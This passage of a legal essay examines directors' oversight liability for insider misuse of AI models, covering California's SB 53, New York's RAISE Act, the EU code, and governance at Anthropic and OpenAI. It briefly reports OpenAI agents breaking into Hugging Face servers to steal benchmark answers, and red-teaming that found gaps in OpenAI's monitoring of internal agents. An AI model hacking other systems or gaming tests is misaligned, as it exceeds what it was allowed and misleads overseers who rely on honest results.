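Stelling and colleagues found that a company would score 75 percent if it copied the best practice of its peers on every governance criterion, compared with a median of 20 percent. Most of what a careful board would want therefore already exists at some AI company, and directors would struggle to claim that nobody knew how to put these practices in place.

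### Outside assessors

In late 2026, two developers began letting outsiders work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators place in banks. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic was willing to do this alone but wanted the rest of its plan for pacing AI development to apply to the whole industry.

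OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The assessors publish their own findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. This is a clear improvement on the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, none of which promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

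*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) reports that outside testers found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents. The tests covered agents, not dishonest employees, but employees instruct the agents, so a gap in monitoring either one could hide wrongdoing by the other.

Assessors could give directors the independent information that most of these boards seem to lack, provided that their reports reach the board and that someone asks them to examine how people use the models as well as how the models behave. Their reports could also increase directors' legal risk, because a published finding about a company's own controls is far more specific than a risk factor or a conference paper. If directors read such a finding and never asked whether managers had fixed the problem, a future stockholder would have much better evidence against them than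 anything in the research literature.

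## 2025 and 2026: laws that reach the internal use of frontier models

SolarWinds's directors won in 2022 partly because no statute specified how the company had to secure its software, which made a break-in a business risk. That defence is much weaker for an AI developer's directors in a case about insider misuse if a law requires the company to control what its own people do with its models.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to manage dangers from internal use. An EU code of practice calls for them to guard against their own staff. These rules make some insider misuse a legal-compliance risk, but they deal only with catastrophes, which most crimes are not.

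### What SB 53 requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law firm Goodwin (2025) described it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers". AGORA's archive copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines these as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

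Each of these companies must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The big developers already had such frameworks, but SB 53 lists ten subjects that they now have to address. Four of them bear on insiders:

- How the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers.
- How it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally".
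- How it protects the weights of unreleased models from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties".
- How its internal governance makes sure that staff carry all this out.

For directors, the most important feature of SB 53 is that a company breaks the law if it violates its own framework. A company's promise to limit a dangerous model to a few experts used to be voluntary, and dropping it risked only embarrassment. If that promise is now part of the company's SB 53 framework, directors who know that managers are ignoring it are knowingly letting the company break the law.

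But SB 53 sets no minimum standard of security. A company has to describe its approach and then follow it, so it can limit its obligations by promising little, and a cautious lawyer might advise it to be vague. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends this kind of law on the grounds that AI changes too fast for fixed rules and that companies have most of the expertise. That is a reasonable argument about regulation, but it still leaves a stockholder with a weaker case than Blue Bell's stockholders had, because federal rules covered ice cream production in some detail.

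Vague wording has already caused one dispute. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released a coding model. OpenAI disputed this and said the relevant language in its framework was ambiguous (Nolan, 2026).

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public-records law. A stockholder could obtain one through a books-and-records inspection only if managers had given it to the board. Developers must publish a transparency report only when they make a model available to third parties. For a model that never leaves the company, such as Anthropic's Model 2, the confidential summary may be the only regular report that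 SB 53 requires.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. Such a fine would be minor for a company of this size, but under the reasoning in Massey, a board that skipped the summaries for that reason would still be disloyal.

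### Warnings that must reach the directors

One part of SB 53 is aimed at the board, whereas Strine observed in the Blue Bell case that food-safety rules usually are not. It requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and to share these reports and the company's responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The company does not have to share a report with an officer or director who is accused of wrongdoing in it.

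The reporting channel could be very useful against an executive. If a safety engineer reports that the chief executive has bypassed the controls on an unreleased model, the other directors should hear about it within about three months, even if the chief executive would rather they did not. Teligent's managers could leave an inspection off the slides, but an AI company's managers would have to break California law to withhold such a report. Once the report arrives, the directors can no longer say they did not know. If the company never set up the channel, stockholders have good evidence for a no-system claim.

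However, the channel is open only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who notices a colleague misusing a model does not qualify, and neither does a contractor, because the late amendments dropped contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised these changes for narrowing eligibility. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, but SB 53 does not require the company to pass their reports on to the board.

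SB 53 protects disclosures only to the attorney general, federal authorities, superiors and colleagues with power to investigate. It would probably not have protected the researchers whom OpenAI reportedly fired in October 2026, since they had allegedly gone to an outside organisation.

### New York and the EU

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought the act into line with California's law, according to the law firm DWT's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model and catastrophic risk in nearly the same words as California's law. Its duties on internal use and on protecting weights from insiders are also very similar, except that the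 framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. The bill has no whistleblower chapter.

New York's main addition is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements. The department already expects the boards of banks and insurers to oversee cybersecurity. A similar rule for AI developers, if the Act allows one, would make it hard for directors to argue that internal access was a matter for managers alone. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), a section of the Act, will also require a large developer to have a current filing with the office before it can develop or run a frontier model in the state.

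The Act gives private parties no right to sue over violations. A stockholder could still bring a derivative suit in Delaware, because the stockholder would be enforcing the directors' duty to the company and using the New York violation only as evidence. Massey's stockholders likewise sued derivatively, though they could not enforce mine-safety law themselves. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

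The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a way to show compliance. Under the code's safety and security chapter, developers should plan for threats from insiders, run background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights, and limit who has access. They should also assign oversight of the gravest risks to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body, which is closer to a direct instruction to directors than anything in the two American frameworks.

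Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025. A company can ignore the code without breaking the law, but it must then show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Delaware's leading oversight rulings have concerned American law, but a Delaware judge would probably expect directors to obey European law where the company does business.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
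|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
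| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Main enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

### Powerful models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published figures on how its models had improved, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum thread about the disclosure, the operation count covers reinforcement learning as well as the original training. California and New York count operations the same way, so many Claude models do not seem to be "frontier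 models" under either law.

A developer that has trained even one model above the threshold still counts as a frontier developer, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same thread, thought Anthropic's most capable models probably had exceeded it. But the duties to have a framework, assess internal use and report incidents apply to a company's frontier models. If an insider misuses a model below the threshold, those duties may not apply, even if the model is better at breaking into computers than anything available when Newsom signed the law. The whistleblower chapter is broader and covers dangers from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer builds, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it.

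Anthropic wants a lower threshold. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, called 10²⁶ a starting point and said Anthropic had recommended 10²⁵ since June. He said the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition.

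In the meantime, directors cannot know which of their company's models the law covers unless managers tell them how much computing went into each one. Developers usually keep that figure secret. A board could avoid the problem by applying the same internal controls to every powerful model.

### How much insider misuse is catastrophic

In both states, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the share price does not count as damage. The model must also do one of three things:

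- Give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- Evade the control of its developer or user.

An employee who uses an unfiltered model to design a pathogen fits the first category well. Anthropic's eleven months without bioweapon filters on its contractor platforms are therefore closer to what these laws address than an ordinary fraud would be.

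The engineer who uses a model to steal from banks probably falls outside the definition, because the theft would have to exceed $1 billion and because the engineer is supervising the model. The category was written for machines acting alone, so the argument that the law applies gets weaker the more carefully a criminal directs each step, which seems perverse. If the engineer gave an agent one instruction and left it running for a week, a lawyer could at least argue that nobody was meaningfully supervising it.

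Private surveillance and political manipulation fit none of the three categories. A chief executive who uses a model to search for compromising material on the directors is not building a weapon, and the model is doing what its user asked.

Secret loyalties are harder to classify under SB 53. Training a secret loyalty into an unreleased model changes its weights, and the developer's framework must address unauthorised changes by insiders. But a chief executive who approved the change could argue that it was authorised, because SB 53 does not specify whose permission counts. A framework that required two named people to approve every change would remove most of the doubt. The tampering with Grok in May 2025 would have fallen outside this requirement because it altered a public chatbot's instructions, not its weights.

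The rules on reporting incidents are narrower still. If an insider accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without authorisation, the company has to report it only if someone dies or is injured, or if another reporting category applies. An employee's sale of the weights to a foreign government would not by itself trigger a report.

An incident in 2026 tested these rules. OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part. A state official told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. LawAI, a research institute, found that three of the four types of reportable incident did not apply, but that the fourth, a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, might have. McCandlish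 blamed the computing threshold instead. Under either explanation, misuse by a single dishonest engineer is unlikely to trigger a report, since an attack on another company by hundreds of agents did not.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety rules (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The definitions could therefore change soon.

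### Could Congress override these laws?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts, or displaces, it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court, or Congress would have to act.

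Members of Congress have drafted at least two proposals. Two House members released one in June 2026 that would, for three years, stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want to override state AI laws, place a duty of care on AI companies, and let the government block unsafe models. Neither proposal seems to have become law by early December 2026.

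Pre-emption might not help directors. A federal duty of care that covered internal use could be much broader than California's list of catastrophes, and it would give stockholders a clearer legal duty to cite. Directors who knowingly ignored SB 53 while it was in force would probably still be accountable for that, even if Congress later pre-empted it.

### Laws that any insider can break

Most insider misuse would break older laws that aren't about AI. A person who uses a model to steal from a bank commits computer fraud and theft, as they would with ordinary software. But an oversight claim depends heavily on whether the company has also committed the crime.

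Under federal law, a company is generally guilty of an employee's crime if the employee was acting within the scope of the job and meant, at least partly, to benefit the company. The company may well be guilty if an employee uses the model to extract a competitor's trade secrets. It is not guilty if an engineer uses the model to steal from banks for personal gain, although the banks may sue it for supervising the engineer badly. If an employee steals from the company itself, by copying its model weights or using its computers to mine cryptocurrency, the company is the victim.

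Computer-fraud law also has a gap when insiders misuse their own employer's systems. In 2021 the US Supreme Court held that a police officer had not broken the federal computer-fraud statute by looking up a license plate for money, because he was entitled to use the database. An engineer with permission to use a model probably does not break that statute merely by using it for a forbidden purpose, although using it to break into someone else's computer is still a crime.

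Privacy law is more useful to stockholders, because it often requires the company to control its own staff. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission accused Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos. Ring gained nothing from this, but it agreed to pay $5.8 million because the alleged violation was its own failure to restrict access. AI developers hold vast numbers of private conversations, and a model could search them for a particular person far faster than an employee could. An executive who used a model this way would have a personal motive, but the company might still have broken the law. The "victim of an illegal act" defence that worked for Marriott would then be much less convincing.

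A listed developer may also violate securities law by misleading investors if it tells them it restricts internal access when its managers know it does not. Corporations cannot legally give free services to a candidate for federal office, so an executive who let a campaign use the company's best model for free might involve the company in an illegal contribution. If the executive instead made the model's answers slightly more favorable to that candidate, it is unclear whether anyone would have broken a law, unless the company had told customers that the answers were neutral.

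### Which breaches could support an oversight claim

Stockholders have the strongest claim when directors knew about crimes committed for the company's benefit, and that claim doesn't require an AI statute. Claims over privacy violations are nearly as strong, because the company has its own duty to control access to personal data and regulators have enforced that duty.

A breach of the company's framework could also support a claim if the broken promise is connected to the harm. Suppose the framework promises that two people will approve every change to a model's weights. The head of security tells the board that managers have stopped following the rule, the board does nothing, and an executive then secretly alters the model. The warning concerns a legal duty and closely matches the executive's misconduct. If the company's only violation were a late quarterly summary, a stockholder could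 prove the violation but not a connection to the loss.

SB 53 strengthens a no-system claim against a board that never received any report on internal use, since internal use is now a regulated subject at a company that depends on its models. Directors would reply that the law regulates catastrophic risk, and that an engineer's theft of $30 million falls outside it. A judge might accept that. But a board with no reports on internal use would have none on catastrophic internal use either, and it is difficult to see how its directors could have been trying to oversee what the law does cover. The stockholder might then get past a motion to dismiss but still struggle to show that reports on catastrophic risk would have exposed the theft.

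Theft by a lone employee, whether from the company or from strangers, remains the weakest basis for a suit if no privacy law or framework promise applies and nobody warned the board. Lawful political favouritism by an executive is also a weak basis for an oversight claim, because there is no lawbreaking for the board to overlook. A stockholder would have a better claim against the executive for using the company's model for a purpose other than the company's interests.

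## Who could sue, and at which AI companies

To sue directors for knowingly letting an AI developer break SB 53 or a privacy law, a plaintiff must own stock in the company and obtain records showing what the board knew. Delaware law must also govern the company, which rules out two of the six leading US developers.

| Company | Incorporated in | Who controls it | Public benefit corporation? |
|---|---|---|---|
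| Anthropic | Delaware | A trust elects four of seven directors; the founders have 50.1% of general votes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Delaware | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and removes all directors | Yes |
| Alphabet | Delaware | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with a majority of votes | No |
| Meta | Delaware | Mark Zuckerberg, with a majority of votes | No |
| Microsoft | Washington | No controlling stockholder | No |
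| SpaceX, including xAI | Texas | Elon Musk | No |

Alphabet's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is a British company, but a claim that Alphabet's directors failed to oversee it would still be a Delaware claim. The AmerisourceBergen suit similarly targeted a parent company's leaders over problems at a subsidiary.

### Texas, Nevada and Washington

Musk moved SpaceX from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, two weeks after a Delaware judge cancelled his pay package at Tesla. SpaceX merged with xAI two years later, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the combined company's value at $1.25 trillion. xAI makes Grok, the chatbot that an insider tampered with in May 2025. If an insider tampered with Grok again, stockholders would have to sue SpaceX's directors under Texas law.

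Texas rewrote its rules for such suits in May 2025. Courts must now presume that a listed company's directors acted in good faith and obeyed the law. To win, a stockholder must rebut that presumption and also prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law, or an act beyond the company's powers. A claim like the one against Massey's directors could still succeed, because it alleges knowing lawbreaking. A no-system claim looks much weaker. A Delaware judge may infer bad faith if a board never arranged to hear about a central risk, but directors in Texas can answer that even gross neglect is not intentional misconduct.

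Many stockholders would never get to make that argument. Texas lets a listed company bar derivative suits by anyone who owns less than a threshold the company sets, which can be as high as 3 percent of its stock. At the value reported after the merger, 3 percent of SpaceX is $37.5 billion. Stockholders may pool their shares to reach the threshold, but only a few of the world's largest funds could contribute much. Stockholders must also first ask the board to sue, no matter how conflicted its members are, and they generally have no right to inspect emails and text messages.

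Nevada, where xAI began, gives directors and officers similar protection without requiring a clause in the charter. They owe damages only for a breach of duty that involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law, and in 2020 the state's supreme court held that gross negligence does not qualify. A stockholder needs at least 15 percent of the shares to inspect a company's financial records, and listed companies that file their regular reports are exempt from these inspections. Since the merger, Nevada law matters mainly for the duties xAI's own directors owe to xAI.

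Washington's law is closer to Delaware's. Its courts follow Delaware on when a stockholder may sue without first asking the board to do so, and they often consult Delaware decisions on directors' duties. But Washington lets a company excuse its directors from damages for more kinds of conduct. It makes exceptions for intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law, improper personal benefits and unlawful payouts but, unlike Delaware, has no separate exception for bad faith. Microsoft's directors would therefore have a better defence than Alphabet's if their only fault were having no reporting system for internal misuse.

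The other four companies could also leave Delaware. In a 2025 case about TripAdvisor's move to Nevada, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors do not gain a disqualifying personal benefit merely because the new state's law makes future suits harder. TripAdvisor's directors had not approved the move to escape any existing or threatened claim. An AI company that left after a scandal would have more trouble defending the move, and Delaware law would probably still apply to what had already happened.

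### What a public benefit corporation owes, and to whom

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) reports that Anthropic's purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for "the long-term benefit of humanity". That phrase might suggest that members of the public have some rights under the charter.

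Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose. But under the same section, directors owe no duty to anyone outside the company on account of that purpose. A bank that lost money to a dishonest engineer at Anthropic could sue the engineer, and perhaps the company for careless supervision, but it could not sue the directors for striking the wrong balance.

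Under Section 367, stockholders can sue only if together they own at least 2 percent of the company's shares or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Listing a company's shares can therefore greatly lower this threshold. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, gave Anthropic's expected value as $1.5 trillion. Two percent of that is $30 billion, but because Anthropic is listed, a pension fund with $2 million of its stock qualifies. OpenAI was still private when it raised money in March 2026 at a valuation of about $852 billion, so its stockholders would have needed about $17 billion of its shares between them.

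A stockholder who meets the threshold still has a weak claim. Directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed and free of personal conflict, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Unless the charter says otherwise, a failure to balance also does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for purposes of an exculpation clause. The stockholder might obtain a court order but would rarely recover damages.

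An oversight claim probably avoids the threshold, which applies to suits that enforce the balancing duty. A stockholder who alleges that directors ignored lawbreaking is enforcing the duty of loyalty, which directors of every Delaware corporation owe. No Delaware court seems to have decided the point, and defendants would surely argue that an oversight claim against a public benefit corporation is really a balancing claim.

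That argument is stronger on some facts than on others. Suppose Anthropic's board discussed whether to let 2,000 engineers use an unreleased model without monitoring, and decided that faster research was worth the risk. A stockholder who sued over that decision would be challenging how the board balanced speed against risk. If the board had never asked who could use the model, there would be no balancing to challenge. And a board that knew staff were using the model to steal trade secrets could not defend itself by saying it had weighed the profits against the crime, because no Delaware corporation may seek profit through crime.

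A public purpose may even help the stockholder a little. Directors of an ordinary software company can say that nobody told them model safety was central to the business. That would be harder to believe from directors of a company whose charter commits it to developing AI responsibly.

### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Buyers received Class A shares with one vote each. Two other classes of stock carry no financial interest in the company but matter far more for control.

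The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Anthropic's Class T stock. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and can elect and remove four of the seven directors. The single Class F share belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders and carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that if most of the remaining founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes generally follow those of the Class A holders.

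The trust picks most of the board, so it looks like the stronger of the two, though Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He expected the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely. Founders also helped choose the first trustees. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), law professor Kevin Frazier called handing such decisions to five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

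Dissatisfied stockholders usually sell their shares or vote against the directors. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic has warned its structure may make directors and managers difficult to replace, so a derivative suit is one of the few ways ordinary stockholders at Anthropic can challenge the board.

The same structure could make that suit harder to bring. To sue without first asking the board, a stockholder would have to show that four of seven directors could not judge the claim impartially. If the claim were that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, misused a model, a judge would readily disqualify him and his sister, Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and board chair. The stockholder would still have to show that two more directors could not be impartial. At least one of those two would have to be one of the trust's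 own directors, whom the chief executive has no power to remove. At eXp, by contrast, one director earned most of her income under a contract that the chief executive could end.

A vacancy can help a stockholder who sues by reducing the number of directors who must be compromised. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one of the trust's seats was empty in October 2026. On a board of six, three compromised directors are enough, so if the two Amodeis were among them, the stockholder would need only one more.

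KSL also reports that Anthropic uses an exemption for controlled companies to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles board nominations. eXp's stockholders alleged that a board committee declined to renominate the director who kept asking about the assaults. The danger is smaller at Anthropic, because the trust can keep its own directors on the board whatever the committee thinks of them. It is greater for the third director whom the founders' votes elect. (The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of two directors, so a complaint could no longer list its absence.)

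Most of Anthropic's new stockholders also face a limit under Section 327 of the corporation law, which requires a stockholder who brings a derivative suit to have owned stock at the time of the wrong. Someone who bought shares on 19 November cannot bring such a suit over misuse that ended in October, even if the company hid it until the following spring. Employees and early investors already held shares in October, but employees may hesitate to sue their employer, and some of the largest investors also sell computing power to Anthropic.

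Stockholders also could not easily sue the trust or the founders' company for poor oversight, because McCormick refused in the eXp case to extend the oversight duty to controlling stockholders.

Unlike any outside stockholder, the trust could act through its directors. If they discovered that an executive had misused a model, the board could have Anthropic sue that executive directly. Nobody would have to show that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue, and the company's lawyers could read every usage log. If the board refused to sue, the trust could replace its four directors. But the trust has no authority over daily management, so it would first have to learn of the misuse, and its information comes largely from Anthropic.

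*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the charter, the by-laws and an indemnification agreement among the documents Anthropic filed. Delaware corporations that list their shares nearly always adopt an exculpation clause and a forum clause, which sends disputes about internal affairs to the Delaware courts. A stockholder suing Anthropic's directors should expect both. A forum clause spares directors from defending the same claim in San Francisco and Wilmington at once, and from facing a California jury, because the Court of Chancery sits without one. Delaware does not, however, let a company bar internal-affairs claims from the Delaware courts.

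Even with an indemnification agreement, Delaware law allows the company to pay a director's legal costs in a derivative suit but not the damages, since otherwise the company would be paying itself. The damages must come from insurance or the director's own money.

### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board then belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the business. According to Fortune (2026), nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him left. An independent review later found that the board had fired him because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety.

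Directors need not fear liability for losing a fight like that one. The oversight duty requires an honest attempt to respond to a warning, and a board that dismisses an executive has made an attempt, even if it then has to back down. The greater worry is that a director who suspects the chief executive of misusing a model may remember how the episode ended and say nothing.

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the corporation's equity and can appoint and remove any director. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who protect charitable assets in their states, could have opposed the change but let it go ahead after OpenAI gave them undertakings.

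Under those undertakings, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' returns, when they deal with safety and security. This is much stricter than the ordinary balancing duty. A committee of the foundation can also require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board.

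The committee's power to halt a release does little against insider misuse, which can happen before a release or without one. Its power over procedures is more useful, because if it treats internal access as a security matter, it could order the company to log every use of an unreleased model and report suspicious ones, though nothing requires it to consider this.

Only the attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's undertakings, so the public has to rely on them to sue. Their advantages over stockholders are that they do not need to own shares, can investigate before suing, and do not have to show that the company lost money. But they have many other cases, and an elected official may not want a long legal fight with a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

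The foundation could sue on the company's behalf or appoint directors who would. But many of the same people sit on both boards, so a foundation director who missed a warning while serving on the company's board would also be deciding whether to sue over it. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with such an overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. Christiano and Kolter can therefore learn much of what the company's directors learn without sharing their legal exposure.

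### Which records a stockholder can see

In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the right to a books-and-records inspection under Section 220, through an act known as SB 21. It had previously been possible to obtain emails if a company conducted its important business informally. Now the statute lists what a stockholder can normally see:

- the charter, by-laws and recent communications to stockholders;
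- minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of what the board decided;
- materials given to the board or a committee in connection with those decisions;
- recent annual financial statements and certain agreements with stockholders;
- questionnaires in which directors and officers describe their outside ties.

If a company has no minutes or other records of this kind, the court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. For anything else, such as an executive's messages, the stockholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular records are necessary and essential. That standard of proof is higher than most plaintiffs face at trial, and the stockholder must meet it before seeing the records.

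SB 21 also made it easier for companies to protect deals with their controlling stockholders. Investors challenged that part as unconstitutional, but the Delaware Supreme Court upheld it in early 2026. The case did not concern inspections, so judges still have to decide how strictly to apply the new limits on inspecting records.

The third item on the list may not cover material that directors receive but do not act on. If a safety team shows the directors a slide about strange activity by an executive's account and they take no action, the company could argue that the slide was not given to them in connection with any action and that the stockholder has no right to it. A judge might reject this, since listening to a report is part of a board's work, but the company's reading would let a stockholder see less of what an inactive board was told. The same argument could come up over the quarterly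 whistleblower reports that California requires.

Most evidence of insider misuse is in company records, few of which reach the board unless someone puts them into a report. Usage logs record who prompted a model, when, and often for what purpose. Chat messages show which manager noticed the misuse and what that manager did next.

This hurts some claims much more than others. A no-system claim depends largely on what is missing from the minutes, and a stockholder can still get the minutes. The stockholder in the Blue Bell case needed little beyond them. It hurts claims against executives most. At Teligent, the best evidence was an email exchange that the company's bankruptcy administrator already had. An ordinary stockholder could now find it very difficult to get such emails.

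After the door-plug accident, Boeing's stockholders asked for documents the company had already produced in a related federal case, to strengthen their complaint in Delaware. Zurn refused in June 2025. According to Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (2025), the stockholders had already used Section 220, the law presumes that a board can manage the company's claims until someone shows otherwise, and no exception applied. The stockholders had to rely on the board's reports, and fourteen months later Zurn found no red flags in them.

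This order of events makes sense because if a complaint alone could open a company's files, lawyers would file one after every accident and then look for wrongdoing. But it also keeps some real wrongdoing hidden. This problem is probably worse for AI companies than for aircraft makers, because a crash brings in public investigators who publish their findings, while an executive's private use of a model may leave traces only on the company's servers.

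Stockholders can also use what others make public, such as criminal charges, a former employee's account to a newspaper, or a regulator's settlement. METR's findings about OpenAI's monitoring of its agents are also public. These sources are fairly good evidence that misuse happened but much weaker evidence that a particular director knew about it.

### What the company can recover

If stockholders win, the directors must compensate the company for its losses, but not the people whom the misuse harmed. The company's losses include fines, settlements with victims, legal costs, repairs and lost business.

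Suppose an engineer uses an unreleased model to steal $30 million from banks, and the banks sue the company. If the company settles for $12 million, pays its lawyers $3 million, and spends $5 million investigating, it loses $20 million. If a court instead dismisses the suit early, the company might lose less than $8 million, although the banks would be worse off than with the settlement. If the directors could have stopped only the last month of thefts, they would owe only what that month cost the company. For the same reason, Boeing's stockholders could not realistically have recovered $20 billion.

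Some of the most serious misuse might cost the company almost nothing. For example, an executive who made a model favour one candidate could affect a close election without any customer noticing, and the company might even gain if the winner were grateful to it.

James McRitchie, who owned shares in Meta and many other companies, tested in court whether directors must consider such wider harm. He argued that Meta's directors should not pursue profits in ways that damaged the rest of a typical investor's portfolio. Laster dismissed the suit in 2024, holding that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that particular company. Directors of a public benefit corporation must also consider outsiders, but that duty does not entitle outsiders to compensation, and it is hard to see how a company could claim money for damage to "the long-term benefit of humanity".

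Delaware judges have other remedies, at least against the person who misused the model. They can order a disloyal director or officer to give up any profit from the disloyalty, even if the company lost nothing. For example, an executive who used a model to trade on stolen information would have to give up the gains. Judges can also forbid further misuse or order an officer to return what was taken. These remedies don't help much if the executive sought and gained influence, which is difficult to return.

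At the other extreme, misuse could ruin the company. The claim against the directors would then exceed what they and their insurers could pay, and it would probably pass to a bankruptcy administrator acting for the creditors, who might include the victims. As at Teligent, the board could not block the administrator's suit. From the first day, the administrator would also have the company's logs and messages, and so might be better informed than any plaintiff who could have sued before the company failed.

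## Applying the test to an AI company today

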